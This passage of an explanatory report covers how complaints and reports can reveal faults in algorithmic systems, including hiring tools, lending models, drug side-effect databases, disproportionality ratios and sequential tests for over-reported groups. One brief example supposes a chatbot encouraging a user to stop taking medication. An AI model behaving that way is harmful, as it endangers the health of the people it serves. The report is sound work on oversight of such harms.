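A rejected applicant has even less information. To complain with good grounds, she would have to know that software scored her, that the employer gave the score decisive weight, and that it had either published no audit or sent no notice. She can look for an audit online, but the first two facts are known only inside the company. The notice is supposed to tell her about the tool, so an employer that illegally omits it also keeps her from learning that she has reason to complain. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who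 has investigated hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser", because they receive a rejection, hear nothing or reach the next round without knowing why.

Employers may also have reasons not to publish. A bias audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because the tools are fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 could also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and so avoid giving evidence to people who might sue.

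The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such tools, and then inspect a random sample, instead of waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* states that the law does not give the Department powers to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and the Department rarely uses it. The auditors also looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and the Department could do the same without a new law.

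### A dedicated AI hotline or existing regulators

No US authority has a general duty to receive complaints about AI. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, collect these complaints through a single online portal. Ideally, all 50 states would run it together, perhaps through the attorneys general's national association, so that people in every state would fill in the same form.

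Frazier argues that consumers are the first to experience faulty or dishonest AI products, and that attorneys general now learn about the problems too late or from unrepresentative news stories. The portal would also ask for reports of good and neutral experiences. Officials could then see what people use AI for, and might discover that existing laws already cover most of the problems. Frazier hopes this would help enforcement and prevent hasty legislation.

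He wants a separate portal because people would find it more easily and the information would reach the right officials faster. The New York test calls support the second reason, since operators on a general line did not know what to do with a complaint about an algorithm. He accepts that the people who write in may not represent the public, that staff would have to filter out fake reports, and that the portal might later merge with existing channels. Inviting praise would make the reports more varied but not representative, because they would still come only from people who chose to write in.

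One argument for sending AI complaints to existing regulators is that people may not know whether AI caused their problem. A woman who is refused a loan can complain to a financial regulator without knowing whether a model, a loan officer or a typing error was responsible. She would complain to an AI hotline only if she had already guessed that AI was involved. New York City's complaint channel under Local Law 144 relied on people making that guess, and it received two complaints.

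Existing regulators also have laws they can apply now. In the EU, a data-protection authority must inform a complainant of the outcome, and she can go to court if it ignores her for three months. By contrast, Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority that receives a complaint to take it into account. Regulators who know an industry can also judge whether an answer to a complaint is plausible. A banking supervisor, for example, will know how lenders usually verify irregular income, which an AI specialist may have to learn.

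Their weakness, as with the US consumer finance database, is that a company may correct one file without the regulator learning that AI was involved. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state in each reply whether software influenced the decision and, if so, which product. Companies have this information, which applicants usually lack. The regulator could then pass complaints about the same product to its counterparts in other industries.

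This would still leave out products that belong to no industry. A person who believes a general-purpose chatbot encouraged her brother to stop taking his medication has no obvious regulator to call, because the chatbot is not a doctor, a bank or an employer. She does know that it is an AI, so Frazier's hotline would suit her much better than it would suit the refused applicant.

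## Who reports, who stays silent, and how well reports track harm

New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which could happen whether ten applicants were wronged or ten thousand. To estimate how many were wronged, an overseer would need the reporting rate, which is the share of people with a problem who report it. Overseers seldom know this rate, and it can differ several-fold between groups that suffer the same harm.

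### Reporting as a product of probabilities

Four steps in the chain from harm to action depend on the person who suffered the harm, and her chance of reporting is the product of their probabilities:

P(report | harm) = P(notices) × P(attributes) × P(knows a channel) × P(writes)

Each factor is a share of only the people who got through the earlier steps. In the first loan example, the factors were 50%, 25%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 2.5%, the share of wrongly refused applicants who complained.

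Suppose the bank's model underestimates the irregular income of consultants with several clients and care workers with several employers, and wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each group. The consultants keep accounts and are used to disputing invoices, while the care workers have less time and less practice with paperwork. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Consultants | Care workers |
|---|---|---|
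| Notices the mistake | 80% | 40% |
| Suspects the model | 50% | 25% |
| Knows where to complain | 50% | 25% |
| Writes | 50% | 40% |
| Complaints per 1,000 wrongly refused | 100 | 10 |

The consultants file ten times as many complaints for the same amount of harm, although they are at most twice as likely to complete any one step of reporting. An overseer who relied on the number of complaints would think the fault mainly affected consultants. This is selection bias, which arises when people who report differ systematically from people who don't, and collecting complaints for another year would not remove it.

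Publicizing the complaints channel would narrow the gap more than shortening the form. If the bank printed a complaints address on every refusal letter, so that everyone knew about the channel, the consultants would file 200 complaints and the care workers 40. If the bank instead made the form so short that everyone who knew about the channel used it, the consultants would again file 200, but the care workers only 25. The gain from the letters would probably be smaller in practice, because people who learn about a channel from a letter may be less determined to use it.

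Some complaints also come from people whom the system treated correctly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, include them in a model of reporting. In simplified form, let h be the share of people harmed, t the reporting rate among them and f the rate at which everyone else reports. The share of all people who report is then

q = h·t + (1 − h)·f, which gives h = (q − f) / (t − f).

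The calculation needs a reference population, meaning everyone who was subject to the system and could have reported. Suppose this is the 4,000 applicants the bank refused, 400 of them wrongly. If 2.5% of those 400 complain, and 1% of the other 3,600, the bank receives 10 justified complaints and 36 unjustified ones. The unjustified ones need not be dishonest, since an applicant with too much debt may believe the bank made a mistake.

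From 46 complaints, the bank could calculate the true figure of 10% if it knew both rates exactly. But if it took f to be 0.8% instead of 1%, it would conclude that the model had wronged 21% of refused applicants, and at 1.1%, about 4%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues accept that they cannot get these rates from reports alone, and look instead for tests that tolerate some difference in reporting between groups.

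### How much harm goes unreported

Medicine has unusually good evidence on how often harm goes unreported, because researchers can monitor patients intensively, count the side effects they find and check how many were reported to the official system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

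Severity made less difference to reporting than one might expect. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin, reached the national programme over six years. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

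Reporting rates vary too much for anyone to estimate harm by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. In Hazell and Shakir's review, the middle half of the estimates put the share of drug reactions that go unreported between 82% and 98%, so a hundred reports could represent about 560 reactions or 5,000. Harm can still be detected when few people report it, though. Fifteen reports were enough to raise the alarm about RotaShield, and many of the unreported drug reactions are presumably side effects that doctors already know about.

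Surveys of health workers give some idea of why harms go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 78% of 55 professionals who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had recognised one. They may have missed every case, but the answer also reflects well on them. Among professionals who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always reported the reactions they noticed. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, Hailu and Mohammed (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report.

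*Patients' identification and reporting of unsafe events at six hospitals in Japan* (2012) found that only about a third of patients who had experienced an unsafe event told staff. Of those who did not, some assumed that staff could see the problem for themselves, and others found it hard to judge what had happened. Some expected no improvement or feared that a report would harm their treatment, much as employees fear reprisals. The hospitals' reporting systems had recorded only 17.1% of the unsafe events that inpatients described.

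Users of AI may be even more likely to assume that somebody already knows about a problem. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can easily imagine that the company watches every conversation.

### Measuring silence through repeat reports

Hardly anyone can monitor the users of an AI system as closely as hospital staff monitor patients on a ward. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to estimate reporting rates without such monitoring. Their method applies to problems that several residents may independently report to the city, such as fallen trees.

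The city does not know when a tree fell, so it can't see how long the first report took. But it does know that the tree was there from the first report until an inspector or a crew arrived. Repeat reports during that period show how quickly local people report a tree that certainly exists. If reports arrive independently at a constant average rate λ (a Poisson process), the estimate is

λ = repeat reports / days under observation,

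with both numbers added up over all incidents of the same kind. The expected delay before the first report is 1/λ.

Suppose ten fallen trees in one district each stay in the street for six days after the first report, which makes 60 incident-days. If the city receives six repeat reports in that time, the reporting rate λ is 0.1 a day and the expected delay before a first report is 10 days. In another district, two repeat reports in 60 incident-days give a λ of about 0.033 a day and an expected delay of 30 days.

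The same model gives the share of fallen trees that nobody reports. If neighbours clear any tree the city has not removed after 20 days, the chance that nobody reports it in that time is e^(−20λ), which is 14% in the first district and 51% in the second. Ten reported trees would then mean about 12 fallen trees in the first district and about 20 in the second.

In their main analysis, the researchers stopped counting repeat reports at the inspection or the repair, or after 100 days if neither had happened. They could not choose the counting period freely, because stopping each count just before the second report, for example, would always have given zero repeats.

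The method assumes that people report an incident independently of one another and at the same rate before and after the first report. It also requires the city to record which reports concern the same incident. The researchers' main model allows for incidents that can attract only one report, for example because an official has marked the tree as already reported. They estimated that 66% of incidents in New York were of this kind. The delays estimated for those incidents therefore depend on repeat reports about the others.

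Liu and colleagues began with 223,416 requests about street trees in New York City between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, after allowing for the type and severity of the incident.

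Reports came faster where the population was denser, incomes were higher, and more residents were white or had degrees. These characteristics overlap, and the study does not establish which of them matters. In Chicago the gaps were also large, but some of the demographic patterns differed.

A simple count of reports would not have shown this. When the researchers compared their estimates with the number of reported incidents per tree in each neighbourhood, they found that areas with more reported incidents were, if anything, slightly slower to report each one.

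The researchers used storms to check their estimates, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. On 4 August 2020, Tropical Storm Isaias hit the city, and the parks department received 15,266 requests instead of its usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For single incidents, it was 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing places and kinds of incident than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

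AI harms rarely produce usable repeat reports of the same incident. Many people can see a fallen tree, but only one applicant receives a given refusal. If a second care worker is refused and complains, she is reporting a separate incident, so her complaint doesn't help estimate how long the first complaint took to arrive. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs or food poisoning.

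They do think it could work for software bugs, which different users can report separately. A wrong answer that a search engine's AI gave to everyone who typed the same question would be a similar case. The company would have to link the reports to one fault and record when it fixed it. Users would also have to find the mistake for themselves, because the reports would no longer be independent once a screenshot of it went viral.

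### Patient feedback and the quality of hospitals

A biased and incomplete set of reports may still contain useful information. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because researchers can compare what patients write with death rates and inspection results.

In *Stakeholders in safety*, Reader and Gillespie (2020) studied 2,017 complaints to 59 NHS trusts, the organisations that run British public hospitals. They compared the complaints with each trust's mortality ratio, the number of deaths divided by the number expected for its patients. Trained coders graded each clinical problem from 1 (such as a minor mistake in pain relief) to 3 (such as giving the wrong cancer drug), and gave non-clinical problems such as car parking a 0.

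Trusts whose complaints described more severe clinical problems tended to have higher mortality (a correlation of 0.27). The number of complaints per 1,000 admissions had almost no correlation with mortality (0.08), and negative language in complaints didn't predict it either. Reader and Gillespie suggest that a dangerous hospital might receive few complaints because patients have got used to unsafe care or expect nothing to change. The hospital may also make complaining difficult or reclassify minor complaints as informal issues.

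Nearly 243,000 incident reports by hospital staff did not track mortality, but staff opinions of their hospital's care did. A statistical model using only the staff data explained 3% of the variation in mortality. Adding patients' surveys and complaints raised this to 18%.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Of the 137 trusts the researchers asked, 59 supplied usable complaints. Severity was also one of four patient measures they tested. If none of the four were related to mortality and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. Severity did hold up better in the analysis that took the other measures into account. Gillespie and Reader later used software to identify likely safety incidents in patients' online comments (*Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, 2022). These incidents were also associated with mortality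 and were independent of those staff had reported.

If the same is true of AI scribes, a hospital would learn more by reading its physicians' comments and rating a wrong dose as more serious than a formatting complaint than by tracking the monthly number of reports.

A regulator has the more practical problem of deciding where to send its inspectors. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, combined comments from Facebook, Twitter and two patient-feedback sites into an average score for the previous 90 days. Only about 1.6% of the 1.3 million tweets they collected were usable feedback about care. They compared the scores with the results of 456 inspections by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates healthcare in England.

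Hospitals with better scores tended to have better ratings. Inspectors rated 70 of the 80 lowest-scoring hospitals (87.5%) as "inadequate" or "requires improvement", but 72% of all the hospitals in the comparison had one of those ratings. The lowest rating, "inadequate", is a harder test of the scores because only 30 of the 262 hospitals received it. A random choice of 80 hospitals would include about nine of those 30. The 80 lowest-scoring hospitals included 14, but a regulator that inspected only those 80 would have missed the other 16.

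The agreement between patients and inspectors may also be partly circular. Griffiths and Leaver acknowledge that inspectors might give too much weight to patient satisfaction and too little to clinical results.

### Restaurant inspections and ethnic bias

*Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2016) describes software that searched social media for signs that a restaurant's customers had fallen ill. Health officials inspected the restaurants it flagged in a three-month double-blind experiment across the whole Las Vegas metropolitan area.

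The inspections guided by the software were 63% more effective at identifying problem restaurants than the usual process. If ordinary inspections found problems at 10 restaurants in 100, the guided ones would find them at about 16. Sadilek and colleagues also estimate that using the software for every inspection would prevent over 9,000 illnesses a year, but the experiment did not measure this. The method is appealing partly because people had written the posts anyway, so nobody needed to know about a complaints channel.

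Other work on restaurants is less reassuring. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho studied food-safety enforcement in the Seattle area and found signs that customers call Asian restaurants unhygienic more often than inspection results justify. They also re-analysed earlier research in which online reviews had seemed to predict inspection results well. That research had compared the worst restaurants with spotless ones and left out most of those in between. When the full range of restaurants was included, the reviews added little predictive power. Griffiths and Leaver's comparison avoids this weakness because it included hospitals in all four rating categories.

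A small difference in the rate of unjustified complaints can send inspectors to the wrong places. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants serving each of two cuisines, and 100 of each are dirty. Customers complain about 20% of the dirty restaurants in both groups. They also complain about 2% of the clean restaurants serving the first cuisine and 6% of the clean ones serving the second. In total, they complain about 38 restaurants in the first group and 74 in the second, although the two groups are equally hygienic.

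If inspectors visited all of these, they would find a dirty kitchen at 53% of the first group and 27% of the second. The city could detect the bias from that difference, but only if it recorded the visits that found nothing. Inspectors can find some minor violation almost anywhere, so if the city kept only a list of violations, the second cuisine would have the worse record because it had received more visits. A model trained on that list would learn to send inspectors back to that cuisine's restaurants.

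The Las Vegas result does not rule out this problem. Keeping inspectors unaware of how the software chose restaurants protects against bias from their own expectations, but not against prejudice in what customers write. Using posts can help inspectors find more problem restaurants overall, even if some of the extra visits fall unfairly on one group.

### Campaigns and strategic complaints

Some people complain because a large number of complaints serves their interests. The US consumer finance regulator blamed credit repair firms for abusing its complaint portal, and a restaurant owner could file many complaints against a rival. Griffiths and Leaver think some gaming of patient feedback is inevitable once inspections depend on it. They expect software to catch repeated comments from one user, or comments from many supposed patients written at similar times or in similar words. They also expect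 the volume of real comments to dilute the effect of any that one person posts by hand to game the system.

The organisations under review may change their behaviour too. Some changes would be welcome, such as staff being more polite, but Griffiths and Leaver warn that hospitals might also feel pressure to give patients unnecessary treatment to keep them happy.

Checks for similar timing and wording can also flag honest complaints. If a union asked its members to report their loan refusals, a bank might receive 100 similar complaints in a week, all of them true. If 400 applicants had been wrongly refused, that would raise the reporting rate from 2.5% to 25% without any change in the model. The increase would not be evidence that the fault had grown, but the bank should still check the cases before dismissing them as a campaign.

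Requiring proof with each complaint is another option, but it can also deter people with genuine complaints. If the bank with 10 justified complaints and 36 unjustified ones demanded a reference number and a payslip, it might cut the unjustified complaints to two but also put off half of the people with good cases. Five of the remaining seven complaints would be justified, compared with 10 of the original 46, but the bank would have lost five genuine cases. It would probably do better to accept a complaint without proof first and ask for the payslip later.

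### Complaints written with AI

When Griffiths and Leaver made their point about volume, they assumed that people typed false comments by hand. But a chatbot can write hundreds of differently worded complaints in minutes, and honest people who use the same chatbot may submit complaints that sound alike. Similar wording is therefore now a poor test of fraud, since it can miss false complaints and flag honest ones.

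Organisations report receiving more complaints that they think were written with AI, according to a National Law Review article that advises them on how to respond. Such complaints are often long, formal and repetitive, yet frequently lack the dates and events that an investigator needs. They may cite legal cases that do not exist, and some go to an organisation that has nothing to do with the problem. The article gives no figures for the increase and says that organisations often can't be sure whether a complainant used AI.

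Organisations must not ignore AI-written complaints. The article cites guidance from several regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection authority, and says that organisations should handle these complaints like any others. This seems right, since a care worker who lost half her income because of the model has the same case whoever wrote her letter. The article also advises against asking people whether they used AI, because the answer rarely affects how the organisation should handle the complaint and the question may make them defensive.

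Long, repetitive complaints are hard to count accurately. If staff log every restatement as a separate issue, they can count one complaint as five. Software that groups reports by their wording, as in the AI scribe study, might group them by a chatbot's stock phrases instead of by the fault they describe. A form with separate boxes for the date, the decision and the suspected mistake would help with both problems.

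Unlike complaint channels, courts charge fees that filter out some claims. In England and Wales, a claimant normally pays between £35 for the smallest claims and £10,000 for those above £200,000. An organisation that charged for complaints would receive fewer weak ones, but it would also lose complaints from people who could not spare the money, many of whom were already unlikely to complain.

Drafting tools could help some of those people, such as a care worker who speaks English well but finds formal letters daunting. In the model of reporting, though, they mainly affect the last step. If they led everyone who knew about the channel to write, complaints would rise from 10 to 25 among care workers and from 100 to 200 among consultants. The care workers' complaints would rise more in proportion, but the gap between the two groups would almost double.

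A chatbot might help the care workers more if it also explained that their refusals looked mistaken and told them where to complain. It would have to name the right organisation, which is one thing AI-written complaints reportedly get wrong.

A bank could test how a drafting assistant affects complaints by offering one to a random half of the applicants it refuses, then comparing who complains in each half and how many of their complaints are justified. Cities could use repeat reports of street problems to see whether neighbourhoods that were slow to report have begun to catch up since chatbots became common.

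## Turning many reports into evidence about a system

The number of reports about a system isn't enough to show whether it has a fault. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with suspected side effects. One of their simplest methods is to compare the mix of side effects reported for one product with the mix reported for others, regardless of the total number of reports.

### The proportional reporting ratio

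Suppose a nonprofit collects reports about software that checks people's identity by comparing a selfie with a passport photo. It has 300 reports about one company's system, and 30 of them allege that the software mistook somebody for a different person. It also has 3,000 reports about comparable systems, and 60 of those make the same allegation.

| | Mistaken identity | Any other problem | Total |
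|---|---|---|---|
| This system | a = 30 | b = 270 | 300 |
| Comparable systems | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of reports about this system that allege mistaken identity, divided by the same share for the comparable systems:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the ratio on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. They counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts differ from what one would expect if the kind of problem were unrelated to the product. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in 20, and the identity example scores about 63. Researchers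 still use these criteria, for example in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*.

The criteria mostly pick out known problems. Among 15 newly marketed drugs that had attracted many reports, Evans and colleagues found 481 signals between 1996 and 1998. Seventy per cent were already known reactions, and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. Reports about AI systems would need similar sorting. For instance, users of a companionship chatbot may report loneliness partly because lonely people are more likely to use one.

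### Why a high ratio is not a rate of harm

A PRR of 5 does not mean that the system misidentifies people five times as often as its competitors. The database contains only reported cases and, as *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out, doesn't show how many people received the product. Suppose this company's system checked 10 million people and the comparable systems together checked another 10 million. There would then be 3 reports of mistaken identity per million people checked by this system and 6 per million for the others. The PRR would still be 5, because people rarely report anything else about this system.

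The PRR can also change when the fault does not. If the company repaired a login problem that caused 150 of the 270 other reports, mistaken identity would make up 20% of the remaining reports and the PRR would rise to 10. The method would also miss a system that was ten times as bad as its competitors in every respect, because its PRR would be 1 for every kind of problem.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, separate three things that people often confuse. A high disproportionality ratio is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting", a calculated number. It becomes a signal in the full sense when someone judges that the link it suggests is new and likely enough to deserve checking. Risk is the probability and severity of harm in the population, which these ratios cannot estimate.

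That judgement requires reading the reports. If most of the 30 people who alleged mistaken identity had taken their selfies in poor light, an investigator could test whether lighting caused the errors. The reports would be much weaker evidence if 20 of those people had copied the same online post. Outsiders often cannot read the reports in full. The public version of FAERS, the US database of adverse drug event reports, for example, leaves out patients' written accounts for privacy reasons.

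Many researchers skip this step. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that a growing number of papers use these ratios alone to claim that a drug causes a reaction or to rank drugs by safety. In response, 34 experts agreed on a 14-item checklist for reporting such analyses, described in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. If AI reporting databases grow, they will probably attract similar papers, since the calculation takes minutes once the data are public.

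### A test for groups that report too often

The PRR criteria also don't account for repeated checking. If an administrator recalculates the ratio every week for hundreds of kinds of problem, one of the ratios will eventually cross the threshold by chance. The sequential test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues does account for repeated checking, though it tests a different hypothesis, that a system harms one group of people more than others. It needs no reports about competing systems, but it does need data on the reference population, because it compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who could have reported.

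Let μ₀ be the group's share of the reference population and μ its long-run share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor β above 1 and tests the null hypothesis that μ is below β × μ₀. If care workers make up 10% of the bank's applicants and β is 1.75, the administrator is testing whether more than 17.5% of reports come from care workers in the long run.

The version that performed best overall works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The administrator starts with an imaginary dollar for each group. Whenever a report arrives, she multiplies the group's money by

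- 1 + λ(1 − βμ₀) if the person who reported belongs to the group, or
- 1 − λβμ₀ if she does not,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a report from a care worker turns one dollar into $1.41, and a report from anybody else turns it into $0.91. If exactly 17.5% of reports come from care workers, gains and losses balance on average. If the share is lower, the money tends to shrink.

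If a bettor starts with one dollar in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the bettor, the chance of ever reaching K dollars is at most 1/K, a result called Ville's inequality. Because this bound holds no matter how long the game runs, the administrator can check after every report and stop whenever she likes without raising the risk of a false alarm above the limit she has set.

She also has to allow for testing many groups. Suppose she tests 20 and accepts a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any of them. She divides the 10% equally, which gives each group 0.5%, and she flags a group only when its dollar has grown to $200. This is a Bonferroni correction, which makes tests much weaker in many settings but weakens this one surprisingly little, because the money grows by multiplication. If 30% of reports come from care workers, it takes about 130 reports for their dollar to reach $200 at a typical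 rate of growth. With 1,000 groups, the threshold would be $10,000, and reaching it would take about 230 reports.

In the actual test, λ starts at zero and changes after each report based on the results so far. Dai, Gradu and colleagues also tried a simpler test that counts each group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds βμ₀ times the total number of reports by a safety margin. One version of the margin guarantees the false-alarm limit at any sample size. A smaller margin lets the test flag groups sooner but guarantees the limit only approximately, for large samples, so they did not let the test flag any group during the first 25 or 50 reports. Work on testing many streams of data at once has continued, for instance in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026).

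All versions have trouble with coordinated campaigns. The basic model treats reports as independent draws from the same distribution, but a union can persuade its members to complain on the same afternoon. With the fixed bet above, 16 reports in a row from care workers would flag that group.

### From too many reports to too much harm

A flag shows that a group is over-represented among people who report. To conclude that the system harms the group more than average, the administrator must make an assumption about how people report, which the test makes explicit.

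Let R mean that a person reports and Y that the system harmed her. The ratio of reports to harms is ρ = P(R)/P(Y) in the whole population and ρ_G = P(R|G)/P(Y|G) in group G. Both ratios count unjustified reports as well as justified ones. The group's relative risk is RR = P(Y|G)/P(Y). Since P(Y|G) = P(R|G)/ρ_G and P(Y) = P(R)/ρ,

RR = [P(R|G)/P(R)] × [ρ/ρ_G].

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals P(G|R)/P(G), which is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If the flag is correct, this is at least β. Now assume that the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average. The second bracket is then at least 1/b, so

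RR ≥ β/b.

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's true risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

An administrator cannot tell from the reports whether b is right. In the earlier example, the bank wrongly refused equal numbers of consultants and care workers, but the consultants filed 100 complaints for every 10 from care workers. If the two groups were the same size and made up all the applicants, consultants would be 50% of the population and 91% of complainants, over-represented by a factor of 1.82. A test with β at 1.75 would flag them. An administrator who had assumed that b was 1.25 would conclude that the model harmed consultants at least 1.4 times as much as the average applicant, although it harmed both groups equally. With the correct b of 1.82, that lower bound would be 1.75/1.82, which is below 1, so the test would not show that consultants were harmed more than average.

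The care workers are worse off, because a group that seldom reports problems can suffer far more than its share of harm without reaching the threshold for a flag. The lack of a flag is therefore not evidence that the system treats a group well.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the method on a known side effect of COVID-19 vaccines, a raised risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), mainly in young men. They took the myocarditis reports about these vaccines from VAERS, the US vaccine database, and ran the test on them in the order they arrived.

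They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. They set β at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's rate for reports of any kind. If that assumption holds, mistaken reports alone cannot explain a flag.

The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. At a stricter β of 3, it still flagged the older group by 5 April, after 80 reports. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times to see how much the results depended on their order. In about 80 of these shuffles, the test flagged some group within the first 100 reports.

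These dates are early compared with a full analysis of US reports, published in 2022, which used data up to August 2021. But the researchers acknowledge that they already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case studies published in early 2021 could have led someone to choose it at the time. That is plausible, though the test might then have started later. An administrator without that hint would have had to test every symptom. With 1,000 symptoms and 29 groups, the threshold would rise from $290 to $290,000, and the test would need very roughly twice as many reports. The bigger problem would be the number of flags, because many illnesses affect some ages or one sex more than others whether or not people are vaccinated.

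The test compares young men with other vaccinated people, not with unvaccinated young men, so by itself it cannot show that the vaccine caused the difference. The researchers also had to estimate the reference population, because official figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together. They multiplied the two, which would be wrong if young men were less willing than young women to have the vaccine.

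### Simulated complaints about mortgages

For the second experiment, Dai, Gradu and colleagues used US mortgage applications from 2019. Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news site The Markup had already found large racial disparities in these data after allowing for applicants' finances. Dai and Gradu's team kept the roughly 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and formed 115 groups from combinations of race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning debts that were modest relative to income.

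Nobody had complained, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. In the first, applicants who were more likely to be victims reported more often, with rates falling in steps from 90% among those with healthy finances to 10% among those who were struggling. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, people in poor financial health reported most and those with healthy finances least. The table shows the average number of reports the betting-style test needed before it first flagged a group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

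| β | Likelier victims report more | All refused applicants report | Likelier victims report less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In the first column, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by about 26. In one of the 100 trials there, the test had not flagged anyone after 40,000 steps. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not invalidate the method's results.

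The other tests did worse. At β = 1.2 in the first pattern, the fast, approximate count needed only 85 reports but tended to flag groups that were somewhat less harmed. The count with the full guarantee needed 2,002 reports, and at β = 1.8 it flagged no group in any trial.

In the third column, the test found groups with a truly higher risk even when the wrong people reported. But that may be specific to these data, in which the groups that lenders refuse most often overall may also be the ones they refuse despite healthy finances. More importantly, the simulated applicants' decisions to report depended only on their finances. Groups with the same finances did not differ in free time, English or fear of the bank, and such differences are what make b hard to guess.

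The measure of harm is also imperfect. It counts refusals of applicants with modest debts, but lenders may have refused some of them because of their credit history. The researchers also divided these refusals by each group's total number of applicants, so a group in which unusually many applicants have modest debts would appear more harmed even if lenders treated all such applicants alike.

A single bank may receive too few complaints for the test to work. The bank in the earlier example received 46, while even the easiest case in the table required about 400. If only 2.5% of wrongly refused people complain, 638 justified complaints would require more than 25,000 wrongful refusals. The test suits a national portal or a very large lender better than a branch network that receives only occasional complaints.

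The test also finds only the groups somebody has listed. The researchers used demographic groups, but they point out that a group could also be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. The bank could define a group of applicants who have several employers, provided the form asks about employers and the bank knows what share of all applicants have more than one. If two groups suffer to the same degree, the test will tend to find the larger one first.

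### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

An overseer with two separate sources of confirmed errors can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose customers' complaints uncover 40 errors in a month, the bank's staff independently find 30, and 12 errors appear on both lists. Staff found 12 of the 40 errors that customers complained about, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all errors, their 30 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 100:

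estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different errors, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Because the overlap is only 12 errors, chance leaves a margin of error of roughly a third either way, even if every assumption holds.

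Independence is the assumption that usually fails. It requires errors on one list to be just as likely as other errors to appear on the second. If staff who notice a mistake advise the customer to complain, the overlap grows, and with 20 shared errors instead of 12, the estimate falls to 60. If staff quietly correct mistakes, those customers have nothing to complain about, so the overlap shrinks, and with 6 shared errors the estimate rises to 200. In general, if shared errors are k times as common as they would be under independence, the estimate is the true total divided by k.

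The estimate can be too low even if customers and staff don't influence each other. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 hidden. Customers complain about 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, a total of 40. Staff find 50% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, a total of 30. On average, 18 errors are found by both groups, which gives an estimate of about 67. Both groups mostly find the obvious errors, so their reports overlap heavily even though many hidden errors remain unfound, and the large overlap lowers the estimate.

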